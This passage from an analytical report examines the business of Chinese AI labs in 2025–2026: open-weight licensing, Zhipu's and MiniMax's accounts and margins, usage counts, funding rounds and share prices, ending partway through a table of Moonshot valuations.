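R1 also changed which companies people admired. Fortune (2025) contrasted DeepSeek's two years of research with the chatbots and flashy marketing campaigns of the big Chinese firms, and the same criticism applied to several startups. The tigers could copy DeepSeek's openness and small marketing budget, but not its finances. DeepSeek didn't need to compete for users because a hedge fund financed it, while Moonshot and StepFun had to show their investors some sign of a future business.

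In July 2024 Liang predicted that "two or three" of the other six startups might survive and that others might change. At the end of 2026 four of them were still training large general models. The other two, Baichuan and 01.AI, had changed much as he expected.

### What the large firms spend and whom they reach

ByteDance planned to spend more than 160 billion yuan ($23.4 billion) on AI-related purchases in 2026, according to a Reuters report that Lin cites. That is about twenty times what Zhipu and MiniMax raised in total when they listed in Hong Kong that January. Tencent's capital expenditure, which includes servers and buildings, was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

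These figures exaggerate the startups' disadvantage in training models. ByteDance's figure is a plan for one kind of purchase, and Tencent's covers the whole company. Much of the equipment also serves cloud customers, advertising and video recommendations. The gap is still enormous, though even the large firms spend modestly by American standards. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, expected AI capital spending in China to double that year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and estimated that the build-out was 15% to 20% the size of the American one.

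The large firms also already have customers. ByteDance's Doubao assistant had about 380 million monthly users and Alibaba's Qwen about 170 million, compared with 130 million for DeepSeek, according to QuestMobile figures in Zhang Yaqi's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, an article on the business site Wallstreetcn. ByteDance can promote Doubao inside its video apps, and Tencent can put Hunyuan into WeChat, while Moonshot had to pay for promotion on other companies' sites.

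Alibaba has been the most open of the four. In 2024 it published more than 100 open-weight models from its Qwen 2.5 family (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang Yiyi, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). Alibaba can afford to give models away, as it could afford the price war, because companies that build on Qwen need servers to run it, and Alibaba rents them out.

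Baidu kept Ernie closed until mid-2025, when it published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Tencent has opened some Hunyuan models. In July 2026, one of its models was among the five most used on OpenRouter, all of which were open-weight and Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). ByteDance has been the most reluctant to open its models. Its research division, Seed, has published smaller ones, but the company built its Doubao business on closed models. Because it had the most popular assistant in China, it had less need for other companies to spread its models.

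### Why a lab publishes its weights

Open weights give a little-known startup a cheap way to reach customers abroad, because developers can find the model on services they already use, and those services supply the chips. By September 2026 more than ten outside companies were offering Moonshot's Kimi K3, many of them on chips they had bought themselves, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026). Moonshot didn't have to build data centres around the world, which would have been difficult for a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips.

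Open weights also make it easier to trust an unfamiliar supplier. A bank that won't send its records to a server in Beijing can run the model on its own machines and keep using that version if the lab closes or a government blocks the API.

Liang's own argument was mostly about people. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because competitors would catch up with a closed model anyway, and that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. In his view, competitors could not quickly copy DeepSeek's team. This argument was easier to make in 2024, when selling API access was not DeepSeek's main aim.

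Outsiders may also improve a published model by training it further for particular tasks. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with other developers' modified versions and found that the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class, though their advantage shrank as models grew. Moonshot probably gains less from this outside work, since few outsiders can afford to retrain a model with trillions of parameters.

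The same study examines whether American chip controls pushed China towards openness. It counted "forks", copies of a software project that programmers make to work on it, in the weeks around major US policy announcements. Average weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This suggests that Chinese developers turned to open models when access to foreign technology looked uncertain. It doesn't show why Moonshot or Zhipu decided to publish their models, since forks reflect users' choices.

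Government policy also favoured openness. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, concluded that official support had contributed substantially to the success of China's open models, though it was not the only cause and might not last. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let factories and logistics networks adopt AI cheaply. This benefits Chinese industry as a whole but does not itself bring in revenue that labs can use to pay their engineers.

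DeepSeek's influence is clearest at Moonshot, which had kept Kimi closed until R1 was released. Zhipu had already published some models while selling others only through its API, so publishing more of them extended an existing practice. MiniMax published the weights of its MiniMax-01 models in mid-January 2025, a few days before R1 was released, so R1 can't have prompted that decision, though DeepSeek's earlier open models or Alibaba's may have.

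### When other companies sell the model

The main objection to open weights is that the lab pays for the training while anyone can sell the result. A company that only hosts the model has no research to pay for, so it can charge less. The research group Epoch AI followed one case in 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported its findings that October. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August and sold access to it on OpenRouter at a promotional price. A day later, 12 companies were offering the model there. Twenty days after that, 26 were, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu.

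Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% over that period. Its daily volume dropped by 70%, even though total use of the model rose by 17%. DeepSeek had the same problem and received only about 8% of what customers spent on its models through OpenRouter.

OpenRouter probably shows the problem at its worst, because it lists competing hosts side by side and lets developers switch between them easily. Customers who sign up directly with Zhipu are less likely to leave over a small difference in price. TMTPost reported that the annualised revenue of Zhipu's own platform rose from $1 billion in early July to $1.6 billion at the end of August, while its models were free to download. In TMTPost's view, Zhipu gives its models away because developers who get used to them elsewhere eventually come to Zhipu. The GLM-5.3 Flash figures suggest that developers may also move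 from Zhipu to other hosts.

Zhipu released that model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work. Moonshot and MiniMax have made their licences stricter. Moonshot published K3 in July 2026 under its own version of the MIT licence. A company that earns more than $20 million over twelve months from selling access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Companies that use K3 internally or build it into their own products don't need one.

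MiniMax sets the same limit for its M3 model but applies it to the yearly revenue of the particular product. Smaller commercial users may use M3 for free if they display the words "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once. Neither model is open source by the usual international definition, which doesn't allow a licence to restrict commercial use.

Goldman Sachs calls this approach "paid weights" (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage in August, and K3 appeared on Amazon's cloud the next month. Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October, reportedly under an agreement to share revenue with Zhipu, so even the company with the freest licence has begun to seek payment from hosts.

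Collecting the money may be difficult. A large customer often buys many cloud services under one discounted contract, so someone has to decide how much of the price is for K3. Moonshot would want to check the usage records, which the cloud company has promised to keep private. Zhang Yaqi also notes that it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, so a host that refused to pay might win in court.

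The retreat has so far affected the terms of use more than the models. Moonshot released the weights of an even larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

### Newcomers from phones, food delivery and games

In October 2026, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three big companies from other industries that were building language models from scratch. It compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The article's tags name miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan, which fit the comparison because miHoYo makes video games, Xiaomi makes phones and Meituan delivers food.

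Meituan has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and says it used only Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). If so, a company outside the AI industry can train a very large model without Nvidia chips. Xiaomi was among the five Chinese companies at the top of OpenRouter in July. Both companies had also tested models there anonymously, as Zhipu does. The developer offers a model for free under an invented name, lets programmers judge it without knowing who made it, and identifies itself only if the reviews are good.

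The newcomers make it harder for the tigers to compete, in much the same way as Alibaba does. Xiaomi can use its own model in its phones and Meituan can use one to run its deliveries, so neither has to recover the cost of its model by selling tokens. Xiaomi could also take business from StepFun, which depends on phone makers that don't train their own models.

### Whether the tigers are still a group

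Funding no longer sets DeepSeek apart from the tigers. By late 2026 it had taken outside money and was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The Low Down published parts of what appears to be a transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May, which neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed. In it, he says DeepSeek has to earn money to survive and that selling API access could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. In 2024 he said providing cloud services wasn't DeepSeek's main goal.

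Journalists have begun to use the nickname for other companies. The "six little dragons of AI" in Zhang Yaqi's headline are three of the tigers (Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax) plus ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The startups and the large firms are also not fully separate, because Alibaba and Tencent own shares in several of the startups.

A more useful distinction is whether a company has to depend mainly on its models for income. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek do. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the newcomers have other income and can treat a model as a cost of selling something else. StepFun is in between now that it sells phones, while Baichuan and 01.AI have stopped competing in general-purpose models.

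In the May transcript, Liang says China has far too many companies building foundation models and that three or four will be left in real competition. He doesn't name them, but by his count at least two of the six companies on Zhang Yaqi's list would not be among them.

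## What company accounts and usage counts show: revenue, cost and demand

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed on 9 January. Both had to publish accounts going back to 2022, so outsiders can see far more of their finances than those of the other four tigers. The two companies have grown quickly but have always spent more on research than they earned.

The table gives Zhipu's figures in millions of yuan and MiniMax's in millions of US dollars. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, listed in the accounts as cost of sales.

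| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross margin | Research spending | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2022 | 57.4 | 26.0 | 54.6% | 84.4 | 143.7 |
| Zhipu, 2023 | 124.5 | 44.1 | 64.6% | 528.9 | 788.0 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | 312.4 | 136.5 | 56.3% | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724.3 | 427.7 | 41.0% | 3,180.4 | 4,718.2 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 190.9 | 95.5 | 50.0% | 1,594.7 | 2,357.9 |
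| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 953.9 | 702.3 | 26.4% | 2,131.2 | 2,072.0 |
| MiniMax, 2022 | none | none | none | under 14.4 | 73.7 |
| MiniMax, 2023 | 3.5 | 4.3 | -24.7% | under 100.4 | 269.2 |
| MiniMax, 2024 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 12.2% | 189 | 465.2 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79.0 | 59.0 | 25.4% | 253 | 1,871.6 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 12.1% | 124.3 | 402.2 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | 116.6 | 95.8 | 17.9% | 296.9 | 358.0 |

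The recent Zhipu figures come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its registered name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The MiniMax figures come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and, for research spending in 2024 and 2025, the website Taibo. The two "under" entries are MiniMax's total operating expenses for those years, which include research. Auditors checked the annual figures but not the half-year ones.

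Zhipu's revenue more than doubled every year, but until 2024 its research spending grew faster. It spent 1.5 yuan on research for each yuan of revenue in 2022 and 7 yuan in 2024. The ratio then fell to 4.4 in 2025 and 2.2 in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's ratio has also fallen, from about 6 in 2024 to 2.5, although it spent more on research in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### The cost of computing

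Neither company reports a single total for its computing costs. Both record most of the cost of answering customers' requests under cost of sales, and the cost of training under research spending, which also includes researchers' pay.

Payroll figures allow a rough estimate of spending on computing. MiniMax had 568 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, and staff cost it $68.9 million over the half-year, including payment in shares. Even if all of them worked in research, at least $228 million of the $296.9 million research budget, or 77%, went on something other than pay. MiniMax attributes the growth of that budget mainly to cloud services for training, so most of the $228 million was probably spent on computing. The same calculation for Zhipu in 2025 gives at least 1.8 billion yuan, or 57% of its research spending. Caixin's figure of 300 million yuan per retraining, or 1.2 billion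 yuan a year for four, therefore looks low for Zhipu.

Capital expenditure is a poor guide to spending on computing. Zhipu's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, from 462.3 million yuan to 74.7 million, while its computing needs were growing rapidly. In 2024 the company had mainly leased its equipment, and it counted those leases as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, which is a running cost. Comparing Zhipu's capital expenditure with Alibaba's would therefore greatly understate how much computing Zhipu was paying for.

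MiniMax owed its suppliers $170.1 million at the end of June 2026, up from $57.7 million six months earlier, according to Bu Shuqing's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (2026), an analysis on Wallstreetcn. The debt was larger than its revenue for the half-year, and supplier invoices of this kind usually fall due within 30 to 90 days.

### Both companies become sellers of tokens

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 84.8% of its revenue from installing models on clients' own machines and 15.2% from its API and open platform. In the first half of 2026, the API and platform brought in 86.5%. API and platform revenue rose from 29 million to 825 million yuan, while installation revenue fell by a fifth, to 129 million. Guo Tian's June 2026 description of Zhipu as primarily a supplier of private installations was therefore out of date.

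Zhipu says it deliberately scaled back the installation business. This may be true, but the installations it still sold also became less profitable. Huxiu's analysis of the half-year results, *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), reports that their gross margin fell from 59.1% to 37.9%. Zhipu had blamed an earlier fall, in 2025, on the extra staff and resources that clients required. Open weights may also have contributed, since a client with capable engineers can install a published GLM model without buying a licence.

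The API business grew because of programming. A coding agent reads the existing code, changes a file, runs the program, finds an error and tries again. Each step sends more text through the model, so one programming task can use many times more tokens than a chatbot conversation. Huxiu reports that token use on Zhipu's platform grew more than fortyfold between the start of the year and the end of August.

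Zhipu achieved this growth while raising prices, whereas Chinese companies had tried to grow in 2024 by charging low prices. In February 2026 it raised the price of its subscription for programmers by 30% and ended the discount for new customers. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025. The average price customers paid had roughly doubled by the end of August, though Huxiu points out that this average also rises when customers switch to more expensive models.

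Zhipu's business may be coming to depend on a few heavy users. Daily use by its ten largest customers grew 98-fold over the same eight months, more than twice as fast as use of the platform as a whole. The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat, because today's ten largest customers are bound to be customers whose use has grown a lot. In 2025, no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

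MiniMax started with consumer apps and moved in the same direction. Its open platform and enterprise services brought in $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, or 63.4% of revenue, up from 30.3% a year earlier. This category includes individuals who pay for a "Token Plan" as well as businesses. Revenue from MiniMax's own apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI, doubled to $42.6 million. Over the same period, the company cut its selling costs by 18%, which it attributes to spending less on promotion.

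MiniMax earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China, down from 71.8% a year earlier. Sales abroad more than tripled, but sales in China grew more than fivefold, so the company is becoming less dependent on foreign customers.

### Profit margins on tokens

Zhipu's overall gross margin fell by almost half in a year because token sales are less profitable than installations. According to Huxiu, the API's margin improved from slightly below zero to 24.6%, which leaves Zhipu about 25 fen of each yuan of API revenue to pay for research, sales and management.

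Most of that improvement had already happened by the end of 2025. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives an API margin of about 22% for the second half, so the margin rose only about two percentage points in the first half of 2026. By the same calculation, MiniMax's gross margin fell by nearly half, from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Fast-growing token sales probably explain much of the fall, because they need a lot of computing. MiniMax compares the 17.9% with the 12.1% it reported for the first half of 2025, and credits the rise to more efficient infrastructure.

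Zhipu's claims about efficiency are also hard to reconcile with its accounts. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports Zhipu's statement that the cost of processing a token had dropped by 80% since the beginning of the year, while average API prices had more than doubled. If both changes had applied to all of Zhipu's API business, its 22% margin would have risen to more than 90%, but it was 24.6% in the half-year results. Some of the improvement may have come after June, since the price figure runs to the end of August. The 80% figure may also cover only the best-optimised part of the system, or exclude computing capacity that Zhipu pays for but doesn't use. The results for the second half of 2026 should help to settle this, since a real cost reduction of that size would clearly raise the margin.

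### Why Zhipu's loss both shrank and grew

Zhipu reported that its net loss for the first half of 2026 fell 12% from a year earlier to 2.07 billion yuan, while its adjusted net loss rose 12% to 1.96 billion yuan. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs that the company considers unrelated to its daily business, and the biggest of these almost disappeared when Zhipu listed.

Before Zhipu listed, its investors had redemption rights, which could oblige the company to buy back their shares in certain circumstances. Accounting rules treat such an obligation as a debt, and Zhipu had to record any increase in it as a loss, although no money left the company. The rights ended on 8 January 2026 and the debt became ordinary share capital, so the 2026 accounts include only about a week of these charges.

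| Zhipu, million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Less: increase in the debt to investors | 429.3 | 22.1 |
| Less: share-based pay and listing costs | 176.6 | 85.8 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |
| Revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| Adjusted net loss per yuan of revenue | 9.18 | 2.06 |

Zhipu's net loss fell by 286 million yuan, less than the 407 million yuan fall in the charge for the investors' debt. Without the listing, the net loss would have grown.

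The adjusted loss is the better guide to the business. Zhipu lost 9.18 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 2.06 yuan a year later, so it is much closer to covering its costs. But although revenue grew fivefold, the total loss still rose by 212 million yuan, because gross profit increased by only 156 million while research spending increased by 537 million.

MiniMax's accounts show the same effect on a larger scale. Its net loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, on revenue of $79 million, but Taibo reports that $1.59 billion of the loss came from revaluing investors' preferred shares. MiniMax recorded these shares at their market value, so its reported loss grew as investors valued the company more highly. Gordon (2026), in the Fortune article *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, puts the adjusted loss for 2025 at $250 million. The adjusted loss for the first half of 2026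 was $293 million, more than for all of 2025, but the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $4.56 in the first half of 2025 to $2.51 a year later.

Zhipu's adjusted loss for the half-year was about $292 million when converted to dollars, almost identical to MiniMax's. Zhipu's revenue was somewhat higher.

Adjusted losses also have a weakness, because they leave out share-based pay. Zhipu gave employees shares worth 558 million yuan in 2025, which cost it no cash but reduced its other shareholders' stakes. A lab that paid its researchers the same amount in cash would report a larger adjusted loss for the same work.

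### What annualised revenue measures

Zhipu's managers told investors at the end of August 2026 that its platform had reached $1.6 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR), according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Zhipu calculated this figure by multiplying its August revenue by twelve, not by adding up a year of revenue.

Dividing by twelve again gives platform revenue of about $133 million for August, or 896 million yuan at that day's exchange rate. That is 94% of Zhipu's total revenue for the six months to June, which was 954 million yuan, and more than its API business brought in over the same six months.

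This growth is extraordinary even without the multiplication, but it may not last. Zhipu released a new flagship model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August, and customers may have tried it without staying. Competitors were also releasing models every few weeks. By mid-September, other hosts had taken most of the OpenRouter traffic for the cheaper GLM-5.3 Flash.

J.P. Morgan analysts forecast less revenue for Zhipu than its ARR implied. They expected 5 billion yuan in 2026 and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to the Reuters report *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (Mo and Baptista, 2026). If Zhipu's monthly revenue stayed at its August level through December, its total for the year would reach about 5.4 billion yuan, even without counting July. The analysts either made their forecast before they knew the August figure or expected sales to fall back.

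MiniMax announced an ARR of more than $800 million in the same month, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). If MiniMax calculates ARR as Zhipu does, this would mean about $67 million in a month, or 57% of its revenue for the first half. Yicai Global describes the measure only as a projection from current business, so the two companies' methods may differ. Yan Junjie said business customers accounted for about 80% of MiniMax's ARR, up from around 30% a year earlier.

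### Revenue compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

The two Chinese companies had combined annualized revenue of about $2.4 billion in August, which is still small compared with the leading American labs. According to Zhang Yaqi's article on Wallstreetcn, six Chinese developers together had 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The six include ByteDance and Alibaba, so the startups' share is even smaller.

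The revenue gap seems wider than the investment gap, since Rhodium Group estimated that China's AI build-out was 15% to 20% the size of the American one. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Rhodium's covers whole countries while Zhang's covers eight companies, two of which earn most of their money from other businesses and may not report model revenue separately. Still, one would expect such a difference if Chinese developers charged less for similar work, and revenue would then understate how much people use their models.

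### Four ways of counting use

OpenRouter's traffic is the most current of the public counts. Gordon reported that Chinese models had passed American ones there by April 2026. Zhipu set a record in August with GLM-5.3 Flash, which it first tested anonymously under the name Ox-Alpha. Zhipu says Ox-Alpha processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days and raised the platform's total traffic by over 20%.

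Token rankings favor models that are cheap or free, as anonymous test models usually are. Developers often send large, repetitive jobs to a cheap model and save an expensive one for hard problems, so a model can lead in tokens while earning much less than its rivals. OpenRouter's counts exclude customers who connect directly to Zhipu or OpenAI and companies that run a model on their own machines. Its users also switch models quickly, which probably makes new Chinese models look more popular there than they are among businesses in general.

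Downloads capture some of the use that OpenRouter misses. Zhipu counted more than 45 million downloads of its open models by late 2025, and GLM-4.5 topped the list of trending models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, within two days of its release. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used. Many people try a model briefly and never use it again, and an automated testing system may download the same model hundreds of times a week. A cloud company can also download a model once and serve it to a million people.

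Scientific papers give better evidence of actual use, because authors normally say which model they worked with. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Software then filtered out papers that mentioned a model but didn't use one in the research, leaving about 157,000 published between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin also looked separately at papers that used only one family of models, since using a single family shows a clearer preference than comparing several.

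The share of these single-family papers using an open-weight model reached 44% in the first half of 2026. Chinese models accounted for about three-fifths of that, or roughly 27% of all single-family papers. By then, the share using OpenAI's GPT models had fallen from 81% in 2023 to 44%.

The tigers' models rarely appeared in papers that used a single model family. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers and DeepSeek in 3%, while Moonshot's Kimi appeared in 19 of 16,125, or 0.1%. By subtraction, all other Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, accounted for about 1.5% combined. Kimi appeared in 4.8% of papers that used several families, but researchers often include a model in those only to compare it with others.

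Chinese models were also much more popular with researchers in China. Among papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimated that 37% of those with a Chinese institutional link used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China, after adjusting for date and field. Researchers at Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to choose open models from elsewhere, so a general preference for openness doesn't explain the difference, though language, price or easier access might.

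This count probably understates the tigers' current position. Papers take months to write and publish, so many of those from early 2026 report work done with older models. Dunivin also removed statements in which authors disclosed using AI to write text or code, because the study was about models as research instruments. This leaves out programming help, which is what Zhipu sells most. Each paper also counts once, regardless of how many requests its authors ran.

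China's official count is by far the largest. In March 2026 the National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, said that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Gordon reports the figure without a breakdown by company or purpose. It presumably includes free chatbots and the large firms' use of their own models as well as paid API calls, and it reveals little about the tigers' customers abroad. The 1,400-fold increase also overstates the growth in useful work, because a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it gives a short answer, and an agent that gets stuck can use many tokens while achieving nothing.

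### Why heavy use can bring in little money

If companies had sold all 140 trillion of those daily tokens at 1 yuan per million, DeepSeek's price for input in May 2024, they would have earned 140 million yuan a day, or about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) a year. Alibaba alone spent 123 billion yuan on capital investment in 2025, according to Gordon. At prices like these, revenue from an entire country's use of AI would cover only a small part of the cost of the equipment. This calculation illustrates scale and does not estimate actual revenue, because prices differ widely between models and many of the tokens were free.

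When a lab publishes its model weights, much of the use takes place on other companies' servers, so the lab's accounts record only the demand that reaches its own platform.

Many users of Zhipu's platform pay little or nothing. In March 2026 it had more than 4 million registered users, while its subscription for programmers, launched in 2025, had attracted about 242,000 paying developers. Other users paid per request, so the share who paid was higher than 242,000 out of 4 million, but registrations are still a poor measure of business. Zhipu now reports 7.4 million users.

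Cheaper models may increase use faster than revenue. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 Flash outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price, so a customer who switches would have to use ten times as many tokens for Zhipu to earn the same revenue. Yan told investors that the next version of MiniMax's M3 model should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, and that MiniMax would also use some of the saving to lower prices and attract more use.

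Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, and thinks only models that can do new kinds of work will command high prices. If Liu is right, a lab has to keep paying to develop new models to maintain its income, because serving last year's model more efficiently won't be enough.

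## What deal reports and share prices show: who funded the startups

Investors have paid for most of Zhipu's and MiniMax's research. Large technology firms and Chinese venture funds provided most of the investment in the startups in 2023 and 2024, and city and state funds became important to Zhipu and StepFun in 2025. In 2026 the startups raised far more from the stock market and a few very large private rounds than from all the earlier deals combined.

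Some of these deals are much better documented than others. A listed company such as Zhipu has to announce how many new shares it sells and at what price. China's company register lists DeepSeek's shareholders but not what they paid. Most of Moonshot's valuations come from unnamed people, who may benefit from a high figure.

Press reports also mix two kinds of valuation. A pre-money valuation is what the investors agree a company is worth before they invest, and a post-money valuation adds the new money. If a company raises $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, its post-money valuation is $5 billion and the new investors own a fifth of it.

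### Alibaba, Tencent and the venture funds, 2023 and 2024

Moonshot's first investors were venture funds, including ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital. They invested more than $200 million within two months of the company's founding, at a post-money valuation of $300 million, according to 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). The figures are unlikely to describe a single deal, because it would have given the investors two-thirds of a new company. The $200 million may combine several investments at different prices.

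In February 2024 Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion post-money. Alibaba stated in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had invested about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. According to press reports at the time, based on unnamed sources, about half of Alibaba's investment came as credits for its cloud service.

If so, Moonshot received only about $400 million in cash from Alibaba. Moonshot could use the credits to train models, its largest expense, but not to pay its staff or rent chips from another supplier. The credits also cost Alibaba less than their face value, since it already owned many of the servers and Moonshot's spending returned to Alibaba as cloud business. A valuation is therefore less reliable when investors pay for their shares partly in credits.

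Tencent and the venture firm Gaorong invested three months later, at a post-money valuation of $3 billion. By then Alibaba had stakes in five of the six tigers, all except StepFun, and Tencent had backed most of them. Meituan and Xiaomi joined some of the rounds. In October 2023, Zhipu announced that it had raised 2.5 billion yuan that year. The investors it listed included all four of these companies, several venture funds and a Beijing fund with money from China's national social security reserve, so Zhipu had some state money from early on.

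### City and state funds, 2025

Private investors had become more cautious by the time DeepSeek released R1. Local governments supplied much of Zhipu's new funding in 2025. In March, investors owned by the city of Hangzhou led a round of more than 1 billion yuan, the Zhuhai state company Huafa added 500 million, and Chengdu's high-tech zone put in 300 million. In July, two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, agreed to invest another 1 billion yuan.

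These deals total about 2.8 billion yuan, equal to ten and a half months of Zhipu's research spending that year. They kept the company going until its stock-market listing but could not have supported it for long. Local funds usually hope to attract offices, jobs and suppliers, and Zhipu's installation business gave it good reason to open offices in several cities.

StepFun depended more on a single city, Shanghai, whose state investment company had backed it since December 2024. By 2026 iFeng was reporting a valuation above 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), but StepFun suspended its listing before stock market investors could price its shares.

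### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu sold its first public shares at HK$116.20 each in January 2026 and raised about HK$4.3 billion ($560 million). MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion ($620 million) at HK$165 a share, and its share price doubled on the first day of trading.

Both companies sold many of the shares to cornerstone investors, who are guaranteed an allocation in return for promising to hold the shares, usually for six months. MiniMax's cornerstone investors included Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority. Zhipu's eleven bought 25.7 million shares for about HK$3 billion. The Zhipu investors who said in July that they would keep their shares included national and local government funds, state-owned companies' funds and private investment firms, according to the business paper 每日经济新闻's *智谱今日迎来首次限售股解禁* (2026).

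| Date in 2026 | Zhipu share price (HK$) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.2 | Issue price |
| June | 2,980 | Highest price |
| 7 July | 1,610 | Last close before the cornerstone investors could sell |
| 13 July | 1,588 | Sale of new shares |
| 31 August | 1,195 | Close |
| 11 September | 793 | Close |
| 16 September | 714 | Sale of new shares |
| 24 November | 329.4 | During morning trading |

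Zhipu's market value peaked in June at more than HK$1 trillion ($128 billion), but that valued every share at a price set by very little trading. The cornerstone investors had promised not to sell before 8 July, and staff and other earlier holders had to wait until 2027, so probably less than 5% of the company's shares could be traded in June.

Zhipu took advantage of the high price to sell 19.78 million new shares for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), completing the sale on 13 July, according to the company announcement reported in 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). That same week, its shares fell after Kimi K3's release.

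Two months later Zhipu raised money again, at less than half the July share price. Its exchange filing of 16 September records 21,965,000 new shares at HK$714. That was 20% below the average of the previous five closing prices, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). Zhipu also issued 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) of convertible bonds, which pay no interest but can be exchanged for shares at a set price. Companies usually set that price above the market price on the day of issue. If Zhipu's shares stay far below it, the bondholders will want their money back and Zhipu will have to repay them.

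Zhipu raised about $9.6 billion in 2026, only about 6% of it from the original listing. The total would pay for about fifteen years of research at the rate of early 2026, though that rate is rising quickly. Investors who bought in July had lost 79% of their money by the time 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) reported a price of HK$329.4, while those who bought at the issue price in January still had nearly three times what they paid. At HK$329.4 a share, the company was worth about $21 billion.

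Share prices remained volatile into December. Zhipu fell by more than 10% during the day on 2 December, and on the morning of 4 December it was up 20% and MiniMax 48%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). Swings this large make either company's value on a single day a poor measure of its prospects. One explanation for the long fall since summer is that Zhipu and MiniMax had been almost the only Chinese labs whose shares investors could buy on the stock market, and this scarcity was ending as competitors prepared to list.

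### Moonshot's rise to $50 billion

Moonshot's reported valuation rose from about $4 billion in December 2025 to $50 billion less than a year later, without any public trading in its shares. The December figure is from Dina's *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (2026), and the information on the January and February rounds is from 红星资本局's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资 正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026).

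| Period | Reported valuation | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $2.5 billion post-money | over $1 billion |
| May 2024 | $3 billion post-money | not given |
| December 2025 | about $4 billion | not given |
| January and February 2026 | from $10 billion to $18 billion | three rounds |
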